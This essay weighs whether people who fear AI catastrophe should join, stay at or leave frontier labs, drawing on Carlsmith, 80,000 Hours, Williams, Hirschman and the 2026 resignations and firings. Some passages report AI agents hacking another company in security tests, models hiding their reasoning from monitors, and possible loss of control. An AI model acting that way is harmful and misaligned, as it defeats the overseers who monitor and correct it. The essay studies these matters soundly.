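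The drawbacks of diversity are clearer in protest movements. *With age comes wisdom* analyses campaigns against governments between 1945 and 2013. Diverse campaigns were more likely to make partial progress but also more likely to suffer internal conflict, which reduced their chance of final success. The two effects typically cancelled out, but in campaigns that lasted several years, the conflict faded and the benefits grew. The Pro-Human coalition was less than a year old in December 2026. Campaigning for an AI law is very different from campaigning to bring down a government, but if the coalition follows the same pattern, its worst quarrels will come early, perhaps when someone next offers it a federal law that preempts state laws.

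## Taking a job at a frontier lab

The Pro-Human coalition keeps the labs at a distance, but many people who fear extinction as much as any protester work for one. Some took the job because of that fear. The usual argument against doing so is short:

1. The lab does more harm than good.
2. An employee strengthens whatever the lab does.
3. People should not strengthen an organisation that does more harm than good.

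If all three premises are true, nobody should work there. Some defenders of lab jobs deny the first premise for at least one lab. Others say that some employees push against the harmful things a lab does, or that strengthening a harmful lab makes no difference if somebody else would have strengthened it just as much.

### Does the lab do more harm than good?

A lab does harm by speeding up AI development and making its rivals race harder, and it may build the system that kills everyone. But it can also do useful things that outsiders can't. Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) lists safety research on the most capable models, credible evidence of danger, and support for the right regulations and pauses. The careers charity 80,000 Hours gives an example in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September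 2023, which tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies.

Carlsmith imagines the AI industry without Anthropic and thinks it looks worse. He admits that this exercise can mislead, because he would also have to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He thinks the company does more good than harm, but is less sure of this than he would like. He is also wary of any defence that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would badly damage its business.

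Anthropic's record is relevant to that last doubt. Its original policy implied that the company would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, but version 3, released in February 2026, dropped this. Anthropic (2026) explains that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. For instance, the research organisation RAND describes the highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

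Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were at first rather negative about the changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy but became more positive. The old policy already let Anthropic loosen its safeguards if rivals did not match them, and it gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. The new version kept the existing safeguards and added regular public risk reports, which also cover some models used only internally. Williams and Freund think being honest is better than keeping a commitment one would not follow. But they think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they note that it still largely judges its own progress.

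The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard every lab's safety commitments as worthless. An earlier complaint concerns at least two early investors, who came away from conversations with Dario Amodei believing that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. By the company's own account, Claude 3 Opus pushed that frontier in March 2024. Carlsmith replies that Anthropic did at first hold back and made some sacrifice to do so, and that giving up a sincere reluctance is different from breaking a promise. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help an applicant much, because critics of the labs predict that good intentions will give way under competition.

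In the autumn of 2026, a draft federal bill leaked that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, objects that the government could halt a training run only by proving to a single court in Washington that there was an imminent risk, and that each order would lapse after 45 days. He does understand why Anthropic would not want to give a hostile administration more discretion. The bill would also have overridden most of the leading state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic has said it will rewrite that part.

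Some evidence also favours Anthropic. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met one of its voluntary goals, an automated way of finding holes in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, nearly three months early. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause presumably costs Anthropic money, although a lab can keep training models without releasing them.

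In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. That seems right. An applicant should give more weight to what a lab is doing now than to what it has promised to do in a crisis.

### Would somebody else do the job anyway?

Carlsmith accepts that, to a first approximation, a new employee multiplies whatever the organisation is already doing, so joining a lab that does more harm than good does harm. But some jobs reduce the harm. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is useful however irresponsible the company is, but that the same isn't true of working in its communications department.

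Replaceability is a different defence. If a job would be done anyway, the person who takes it is responsible only for the difference between their work and their replacement's. This difference is their counterfactual impact, and a simple formula shows what it depends on:

Effect of taking the job = (*S* + *I* − *C*) − *p* × (*s* + *i* − *c*)

*S* is the good the applicant does through safety work, *I* is the good they do by influencing colleagues and managers, and *C* is the harm they do by making AI more capable. The lowercase letters are the same quantities for the likely replacement, and *p* is the chance that the lab would otherwise fill the post. These invented scores compare a safety job with a job training more powerful models. One point is a one-in-a-million change in humanity's chance of survival, or 8,000 lives in expectation.

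| | Safety job: applicant | Safety job: replacement | Capability job: applicant | Capability job: replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety work | +10 | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| Influence | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Capability gains | −5 | −3 | −20 | −19 |
| Total | +7 | +3 | −18 | −19 |

If the lab is certain to fill both posts, taking the safety job is worth 7 − 3 = 4 points. Taking the capability job is worth −18 + 19 = 1 point, even though the work itself does a lot of harm. Some people defend capability jobs this way. One commenter in an online debate about lab jobs argued that a worried engineer takes a job that would otherwise go to somebody unworried, and that managers find it harder to dismiss an engineer's fears than those of someone whose whole job is safety.

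Small changes to the assumptions overturn that defence. Taking the capability job does harm if there is more than about a 5% chance that the post would otherwise stay empty, or if the applicant is slightly better at the work than the table assumes, so that *C* is 22 instead of 20. 80,000 Hours points out that a job offer is itself evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next person, and that high salaries suggest the labs are short of talent. The formula also leaves out the possibility that the person who would otherwise have been hired may build models for a rival.

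For the safety job, by contrast, replaceability reduces the good the applicant does, from 7 points if nobody else would fill the post to 4 if someone certainly would. Taking the job could still do net harm if safety research advances capabilities enough. The table assumes half a point of harm for every point of safety. At two points of harm, the applicant's total would be −8 and the replacement's −6, so taking the job would do 2 points of harm even if a replacement were certain. The break-even rate is 1.5 points of harm per point of safety, or 1 if the applicant has no influence on the lab.

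A positive score isn't enough to justify taking the job, either. If the applicant could do 5 points of good at an outside group such as METR, the lab job would be the worse choice by a point.

### Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

Carlsmith spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded much AI safety work, before joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude, and the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. He joined even though he puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits and thinks Anthropic might be the company that does it. In his view, no lab has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He thinks the medical and economic benefits don't justify the risk, and that the only good reason to try to build superintelligence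 now is that somebody else might build it anyway.

Carlsmith doesn't treat Anthropic's overall effect as decisive. He knows safety-focused people at institutions he thinks are much more likely than Anthropic to be doing net harm, and it seems to him that these people are right to be there. He admits that this is an intuition, and intuitions about one's friends are not strong evidence. But the scores for the safety job support the same conclusion, since they don't depend on the lab as a whole doing good.

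It is harder to say how much good Carlsmith's own job does. He concedes that most of the extinction risk from misaligned AI probably comes from systems that disobey their constitution, and a better constitution wouldn't help with those. But he argues that obedient models may still be dangerous if their instructions are bad, that the line between obeying and disobeying is blurred, and that the constitution could also affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

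Some advocates of capability restraint think people should work for it from outside the labs, which have strong incentives to resist it. Carlsmith supports restraint but points out that many versions of it are meant to allow more time for safety research, which somebody has to do. He adds that a lab can itself help by sharing evidence of danger or supporting regulation.

He also considers several ways in which taking the job might do harm whatever he achieves in it.

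- **Talent.** Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, which encourages groupthink and may make the wider community reluctant to criticise the company. Carlsmith mostly just accepts this cost.
- **Speech.** Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he can otherwise write freely as long as he speaks only for himself. He expects informal pressure too, and says he would regard being unable to write what he wants as a strong reason to leave. His later essay on restraining AI development suggests that the arrangement has worked so far.
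- **Judgment.** People tend to absorb their colleagues' views. Carlsmith published his own before he joined and plans to keep talking to outsiders, but he won't promise never to move closer to Anthropic's position. This is reasonable, though somebody whose judgment has drifted may not notice. The published record at least lets other people check.
- **Equity.** Employees who own shares lose money if the company puts safety before sales. Carlsmith intends to live in a way that would let him leave, or see the shares lose their value, without hardship.
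- **Endorsement.** Outsiders may trust Anthropic more because he works there. He says that some of this is accurate, since he would be less comfortable at some of its competitors, and he wrote the essay partly to show how limited his approval is. But far more people will hear that he joined than will ever read it.

Readers pressed Carlsmith hardest on accepting equity in Anthropic. One argued that someone who helps judge whether Claude is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by deciding that it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that this was a conflict of interest, but said he would accept the shares for now and might give them up later. He acknowledged that his reasons included his family and his own freedom as well as donations to charity. An Anthropic employee who also holds shares said that friends and status distorted their own thinking far more than the shares did, which may be true but does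 little to ease the concern about bias.

Another reader asked why Carlsmith had not signed the 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which seemed to express his own view. He replied that he wanted to think more about its demand for strong public support and might still sign.

The bluntest critic of Carlsmith's essay thought it made a complete case for not working at Anthropic and then reached the opposite conclusion. Someone else replied that Carlsmith simply weighed the objections differently. The critic's more specific complaint was that Carlsmith had ignored the option of working against the labs, for example by lobbying for a treaty. Carlsmith says much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more good elsewhere, but he chose not to explain his thinking on that, so readers can't check the comparison that matters most to his decision.

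### The case for refusing

Joe Rogero, an AI safety advocate, tells any software engineer who asks about working at a frontier lab not to do it. He thinks the labs' main product is research that brings superhuman machines closer, and no lab is on track to make such machines safe. Most of their safety work allows or excuses further scaling without solving the hard problems. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as alignment research and turned chatbots into a successful product.

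Rogero credits the labs with some good research but doubts that one more researcher would improve the odds much, or that a new employee could slow a company whose pace depends on its most reckless rival. Rogero cares less about which lab has the most promising plan than about which would notice that its plan was failing and stop, and thinks no major lab would. Rogero advises people who want to help to work on policy, or for research groups that are not trying to build superintelligence.

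One reader called this selective fatalism, arguing that if a lab has even a 20% chance of building a safe superintelligence, someone who raises that to 20.01% saves 800,000 lives in expectation. Another reader answered that the same person's work might bring superintelligence sooner and leave researchers outside the labs too little time to find a better solution. This is the same question about capability gains as in the table, and nobody has measured the answer.

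Another objection was that somebody has to put alignment research into practice, and good ideas from outside might never reach the models if the labs employed no alignment researchers. Rogero thought that a lab's ordinary engineers could probably follow a reliable published method if one existed. That may be true, but current methods are unfinished, and people have to adapt them to each new model.

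Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, gives four reasons why even safety staff do harm:

- Engineers make models more complex faster than anyone can invent ways of containing them.
- Safety research helps the labs to build and sell more capable systems.
- Under competitive pressure, managers can move safety staff to work they never agreed to do.
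- A safety team makes the lab look responsible to recruits, politicians and customers.

If the first reason is right, the applicant's safety work has almost no value, and the second and fourth add to the harm. But the harm from the second varies a great deal between projects. A method that makes a chatbot follow instructions helps the lab sell it, whereas a test that shows a model deceiving its developers may delay its release. The fourth applies more strongly to good researchers, because they improve the lab's reputation more. Ellen accepts this and would rather see less talented people with worse reputations join the labs.

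Carlsmith is nearly as gloomy as Rogero about the labs' plans. He describes the best plan he knows of as either getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem for us. The two disagree mainly about whether a bad plan is worth improving. Someone who thinks the labs will fail whatever anyone does inside them should work to stop the labs, but if a little more safety research might decide the outcome, as others think, there is a reason to do that research at a lab, where the models are.

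### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours' standing recommendation on lab jobs is "it's complicated". It thinks that some jobs in safety research, information security and company safety policy are among the most useful anywhere. But it advises people to avoid most other posts, including sales, fundraising and research that makes models more powerful, unless they are very confident that the company is a force for good. Its rule of thumb is that people shouldn't do work whose main effect is to speed up progress towards transformative AI, though it allows exceptions. It advises those who do join to keep friends and savings outside the company and be ready to quit.

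80,000 Hours last substantially revised that article in August 2024, and its newer advice is more urgent. In October 2026, it told lab staff to ask whether their current project was their best opportunity to delay recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, or to stop it going badly wrong, and to move immediately if it wasn't. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* warns lab employees that their influence "may disappear soon". Rodriguez (2026), in *It's still up to us in 2027*, a cross-post of the charity's podcast, wants people inside and outside the companies to push them to slow down. The post also reports the view of Claire Zabel, who works for a large funder of AI safety projects, that how lab employees use their voice may matter more than anything else they do there.

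The new urgency weakens one of the reasons for taking a lab job. The 2023 article treats career capital (skills, contacts and credentials) as a major benefit, especially for people early in their careers. But Rodriguez thinks AI development could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months. If that is right, new recruits have little time to use what they learn. They also have less influence than people who have been there for years. The advice to speak up therefore suits current lab employees better than people deciding whether to join.

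80,000 Hours discloses a connection to Anthropic. Its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and led the work on version 3 of the company's scaling policy. The connection is a reason to read the charity's advice carefully, but it did not stop Wiblin from urging Anthropic's staff to object to the draft bill. Ellen has also complained that the charity's job board sends people straight to lab vacancies, some of them outside safety, without the warnings in its articles. Staff removed one of the listings but defended the others.

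### George the chemist

So far the dispute has been about consequences. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) that good consequences on balance may not be enough to justify a choice. In one of his examples, George, who has a doctorate in chemistry, can't find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which is hard on their small children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the post will certainly go to a chemist without these scruples, who will probably pursue the research more eagerly.

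George's case has the same structure as the capability job in the table. The work does harm, but George would probably do less harm than his replacement. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on everyone's welfare, would tell him to take the post. Williams thought this answer was wrong, and that it was also wrong to treat it as obvious.

Williams's objection concerns integrity, by which he means acting on the commitments that people build their lives around. George's opposition to these weapons may be one such commitment. Utilitarianism requires him to set it aside whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would have better results. He would then become a channel for everyone else's choices, and his actions would no longer express what he cares about. Williams also thought that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, as distinct from what they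 fail to stop others doing. 80,000 Hours similarly says that there is a strong common-sense case against doing work one believes to be harmful, even if it would get done anyway.

Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In his other famous example, a captain will have twenty prisoners shot unless a traveller shoots one of them, in which case the other nineteen will go free. Williams thought the traveller should probably shoot, but that the decision was harder than a utilitarian would suggest.

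George's case differs from a safety researcher's because George would be making the weapons himself. For someone whose deepest commitment is to preventing an AI catastrophe, safety work at a lab may express that commitment, and refusing the job could sacrifice more integrity than taking it. George's case does fit an engineer who fears superintelligence but trains larger models because someone less worried would otherwise do it. On Lepora and Goodin's graded account of complicity, that engineer would also bear more blame than the safety researcher.

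Consequentialists reply that other people have commitments too, and can't pursue them if they are dead. If George refuses and the weapons turn out worse, their victims suffer so that he can keep a clear conscience. In the table, the capability job is worth one point, or 8,000 lives in expectation, and it would be strange to let 8,000 people die because saving them felt like betraying oneself. Consequentialists can count George's distress too, but it would hardly ever change the answer when so many lives are involved.

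That reply would be convincing if anyone knew the numbers. The single point of benefit is the difference between two large harms, −18 and −19, and a 10% error in either could reverse the sign. The engineer making the estimate also wants a well-paid and interesting job, so they will probably find quite often that it favours building dangerous models. Consequentialists such as Peter Railton have argued that people may do more good by keeping firm commitments than by recalculating each time. A consequentialist therefore has good reason to refuse capability jobs as a rule, even without accepting Williams's view of integrity.

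### If everyone in the same position chose alike

Replaceability arguments apply to one applicant at a time. Suppose that a lab has 1,000 capability posts and 1,500 qualified applicants, of whom 800 fear extinction. If one of the 800 refuses, the lab hires someone else. If all 800 refuse, only 700 applicants remain and 300 posts stay empty. The first 500 refusals change nothing, but each one after that leaves another post empty. All 800 could accept jobs because each thinks that refusing alone would change nothing, although together they could have left nearly a third of the posts unfilled.

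Ellen argues that taking a lab job is not a purely individual choice. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending lab jobs and said openly that the labs had not kept their side of the bargain on safety, a whole community might come to think the work should be restricted. In October 2026, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio likewise addressed a group when he urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs.

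Some decision theorists go further and say that people should choose as if they were choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. Carlsmith considers this view when he asks whether Anthropic should shut down in the hope that all labs would do the same. He thinks not, because some rivals say they will race regardless, so their choices don't depend on the reasoning that would lead Anthropic to stop. His reply applies less well to Anthropic's engineers, because safety-minded engineers read many of the same essays and often know each other. One person's reasons for joining are therefore likely to persuade others, particularly if that person publishes them.

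Even if safety-minded people all make the same choice, it need not be to refuse every lab job. If they all turned down capability work, the labs would probably slow down, at least until they had trained or poached replacements. If they all turned down safety work too, the labs determined to race would still race, with no one on staff to check whether the next model was safe.

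## Staying to object or leaving in public

People who already work at a frontier lab face a different choice from applicants. If they come to think the lab is reckless, they can object from inside, leave quietly, or leave and say publicly why. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, explains how these responses affect one another. Exit means leaving an organisation that is getting worse. Voice means trying to change it by complaining to its managers or to anyone who can put pressure on them.

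### Hirschman on exit and voice

Managers have more reason to listen to people who might leave. Suppose thirty engineers want a lab to postpone a dangerous training run. Postponing would cost the lab $50 million, and losing the engineers would cost $2 million each. If all thirty credibly threaten to resign, the lab saves $10 million by giving in. If they resign without asking for anything, the lab loses $60 million and trains the model anyway. The figures are invented, but they show why threatening to leave can achieve more than leaving. The engineers also have to act together, since losing only ten would be cheaper than the delay.

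Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman began with the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad even though trucks competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service would have complained loudest, but they switched to trucks. The state covered the railway's losses, so its managers could ignore both the lost revenue and the few complaints that remained. Similarly, if the employees most worried about safety are the first to leave a lab, those who remain will object less.

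Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes people stay and try to improve an organisation for longer than they otherwise would. It can keep good critics inside for too long. Hirschman discusses officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to expect their doubts and discounted them. James Thomson, a former official whom Hirschman cites, recalled that Johnson greeted one of the doubters as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

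People who stop buying a bad car no longer have to put up with it, but an official who resigns from a government heading for nuclear war can still die in the war. Hirschman thought this gave influential people a reason to stay. He even suggested, with some irony, that the most dangerous governments need a few spineless officials who will still be inside when the crisis comes. But the same reasoning can excuse staying forever, because each insider seems more necessary as things get worse. When people can't escape a harm by leaving, Hirschman thought the real choice was between objecting from inside and objecting from outside. Lab employees who fear extinction face the same choice, since quitting wouldn't protect them from it.

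### The July letter

In 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier labs signed an open letter asking the companies to protect whistleblowers and welcome criticism, as Quartz reported. By September 2026, 1,386 people had signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Financial Express (2026). On the first day, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count based on LinkedIn headcounts in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Of the first 1,134 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 were anonymous.

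The objection was unusual. Its signatories asked the US government to support work on ways of pacing AI research, but they asked nothing of their employers and did not threaten to leave. Dario Amodei signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

Nate Soares thought the letter was "softpedaling". He particularly disliked the phrase "to realize AI's potential", because AI also has the potential to kill everyone. Mowshowitz would also have gone further, but thinks, probably rightly, that the letter had to be ambiguous to get so many signatures. The ambiguity also let the companies endorse it without promising to do anything differently.

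The day after the letter came out, Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training, partly in response to such concerns, while they investigated what their models had done in security tests. Both were reportedly still working on more powerful models. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed, because a lab whose agents have just hacked another company already has plenty of reason to stop and investigate.

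The federal government, which the letter addressed, was less receptive. President Trump said in September that the only guardrail the country needed was a "strong and smart" president. But the letter may still have helped by showing worried employees how many of their colleagues agreed with them.

### Objecting inside OpenAI

Employees have sometimes won concessions by objecting inside a lab. William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years, describes one case in *Principles for the AGI Race*. In 2023 OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous models. The first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release a model it had rated a "critical" risk, meaning one that could endanger humanity as a whole. Saunders and several others argued for a commitment not to release high-risk or critical-risk models unless OpenAI could reduce the risk, and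 the company adopted that commitment.

However, the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers, and many or all of the people who had spoken up in that discussion later left. The commitment remained without the people most likely to insist on it, which is the loss of voice that Hirschman described. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led the Superalignment team, also left. OpenAI then disbanded the team, saying that others would continue its work. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks.

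Saunders first planned to leave quietly, to avoid making trouble for colleagues who thought it worth staying. He changed his mind because of OpenAI's exit agreements, which threatened departing employees with the loss of vested shares worth millions if they criticised the company. OpenAI backed down after the agreements became public. Agreements like these stop people from speaking out after they leave, and make a threat to leave and speak out much less credible.

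A more recent objection failed. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a letter that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October 2026. According to the letter, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. On the day of the letter, OpenAI said that its new monitors, run on a replay of the breach, had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests that the two employees were right, although it is easier to catch an attack that one has already studied.

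### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint from The Wall Street Journal, gives the fullest account. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on why companies should preserve a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that lets people monitor what the model is doing. In the summer of 2026 Balesni and others proposed that the labs agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't see, and he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside group investigating the Hugging Face breach.

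On 1 September a news site reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak. Its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of the Signal chats with Greenblatt had disappearing messages turned on. OpenAI dismissed all three researchers about a week later.

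OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), it refers to a "significant breach of trust" that goes beyond what the three have described, and says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It had not approved the use of Signal, but says this was not the only reason for the firings. It has not given the public further details.

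The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. Korbak says talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with them but put nothing in writing. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters.

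Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for its silence, and the researchers could have raised legitimate concerns and still broken a confidentiality rule. But Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, largely because of the company's record.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. Those employees don't know what the three did wrong either, so the safest course for them is to avoid outside safety groups and keep quiet. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and stay open to discussion with other safety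 researchers. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed, but Mowshowitz points out that it would have said so either way. Publishing the rules would be more convincing, because employees could then see what they are allowed to do.

### The resignations of August and September

WSFL-TV's *AI safety shake-up* describes two researchers' public departures in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig quit OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a letter warning that the "world is in peril". Neither departure drew nearly as much reaction as Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September.

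Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026 because he thought it took safety more seriously. In his resignation post, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to win the race themselves. He called this a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

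According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, Coxon took his concerns to managers at Anthropic before leaving and considered moving to a safety role, but "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". He also consulted Kokotajlo, who told him that leaving was right. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports that he gave up Anthropic shares that were about two months from vesting. Giving up that stake makes it harder to suspect him of talking about extinction to make the company's products sound impressive, a motive people often attribute to lab staff.

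Three safety researchers announced their own departures within a week.

| | Former job | Left | Went to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joe Benton | Safety research, Anthropic | Late August | METR |
| Josh Engels | Safety research, Google DeepMind | Late August | METR |
| Bilal Chughtai | Safety research, Google DeepMind | Announced 14 September | A role helping more people to work on catastrophic AI risk |

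Benton wants companies to disclose how close they are to recursive self-improvement, report accidents and near misses, and let independent assessors check that they meet minimum standards. He argued that a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. According to DNA India (2026), Engels enjoyed his job and had turned down offers from OpenAI and Anthropic. He left because he thinks nobody knows how to make self-improving AI reliably safe. Chughtai called on the companies to slow down and coordinate.

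Benton and Engels had left before Coxon resigned, so he can't have caused their departures, but his post made it a good moment to explain them. Hirschman's worry about losing the best critics applies more to these three than to Coxon, because they did safety work and he trained models. But Benton and Engels are still trying to influence the labs through METR, which has some access to the labs.

### What the resignations changed

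Coxon's resignation prompted discussion inside the labs. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, quotes an Anthropic employee who wrote that he had taken "the group chat public". Some employees urged their executives to pause development. Altman told OpenAI staff that week that he was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, and that Saturday Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. Amodei also said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

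But the labs were already moving this way. Altman had talked about slowing down in July. METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face breach in late August, and Coxon himself said that it helped to change his mind. Days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. On 4 September the lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI had urged the labs to agree on how to pace development (New York State Assembly, 2026). Coxon probably had more effect on when the executives spoke than on what they believed. Talking about slowing down also doesn't mean that a lab has slowed down. By late October OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models, according to the House Democrats, but it had its own security incidents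 to deal with.

The effect on politicians is easier to see. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within days. Their ideas ranged from a special committee to the Sanders and Casar bill. But Republican leaders showed little urgency, and the House was due to sit for only four more days before the November elections. A senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought that Coxon was wrong and that such extreme predictions usually undermine their makers' credibility.

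New York City offers the most direct link. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited Coxon to testify on 5 October about a package of AI bills, one of which would give whistleblowers a share of any fines resulting from their reports. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports his view that a proposed "kill switch" might help for a while but that frontier development needed to slow down. He was there because he had resigned, but it is unclear whether his testimony will lead the council to pass a law.

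Critics called the resignation part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that favours the biggest companies. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own, then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, some of whom helped spread his message. Planning the publicity doesn't make the resignation insincere, but someone without those contacts might have had much less effect.

The effect on Coxon's conscience is the hardest to check. He told reporters that his unease built up gradually until "it kind of snapped". That is good evidence of how he felt, but not of whether he was right to leave. According to the accounts of complicity discussed earlier, resigning stopped Coxon from contributing further but didn't undo his three years of training models. He might partly repair that by warning people, if the warnings work.

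### Evan Hubinger's reply

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's post by agreeing with him and saying that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger meant a plan for aligning superintelligence, and he said Anthropic was "trying its best" but was not on track to have one. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought the risk from present models was low and was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

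The lack of a plan is a reason for Hubinger to stay if there is still time to find one and Anthropic is a good place to look. Without those conditions, it looks like a reason to leave, or at least to stop. His view that present models are fairly safe supports the idea that there is still time, though he also said that recursive self-improvement was coming faster than Anthropic had expected. Coxon would probably dispute that Anthropic is a good place to look. He wrote that trying to solve alignment at racing speed should require extraordinary confidence that nothing better is available, and he was optimistic that the American labs could agree to slow down.

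Hubinger's reply also shows the advantage of objecting from inside. When the head of alignment science says that Anthropic has no plan, the company can't easily dismiss him as out of touch. Coxon's knowledge will go out of date within months, but Hubinger can say next year whether the company still lacks a plan.

Coxon resigned without asking everyone else to do the same. He ended his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish, by asking lab researchers whether they should keep their heads down or use the moment to demand different conditions. Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, similarly encouraged those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". She was announcing the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help employees hold companies to their safety commitments. If the coalition could get hundreds of engineers to make the same demand,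 they would have bargaining power that a single resignation lacks.

### Yoshua Bengio's appeal

On 8 October, the day the three dismissed researchers published their letter, Yoshua Bengio asked people who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. Bengio (2026) addressed the appeal, published by Transformer, to researchers he had trained or whose work built on his. He wrote that he had played down the dangers for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and he suspected that lab employees were doing the same.

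He granted that lab employees have real reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public, and he said he wasn't judging them. But he thought that safety work at the companies wasn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that America must beat China, and each company's belief that only it would deploy the technology morally. He didn't expect governments to regulate in time.

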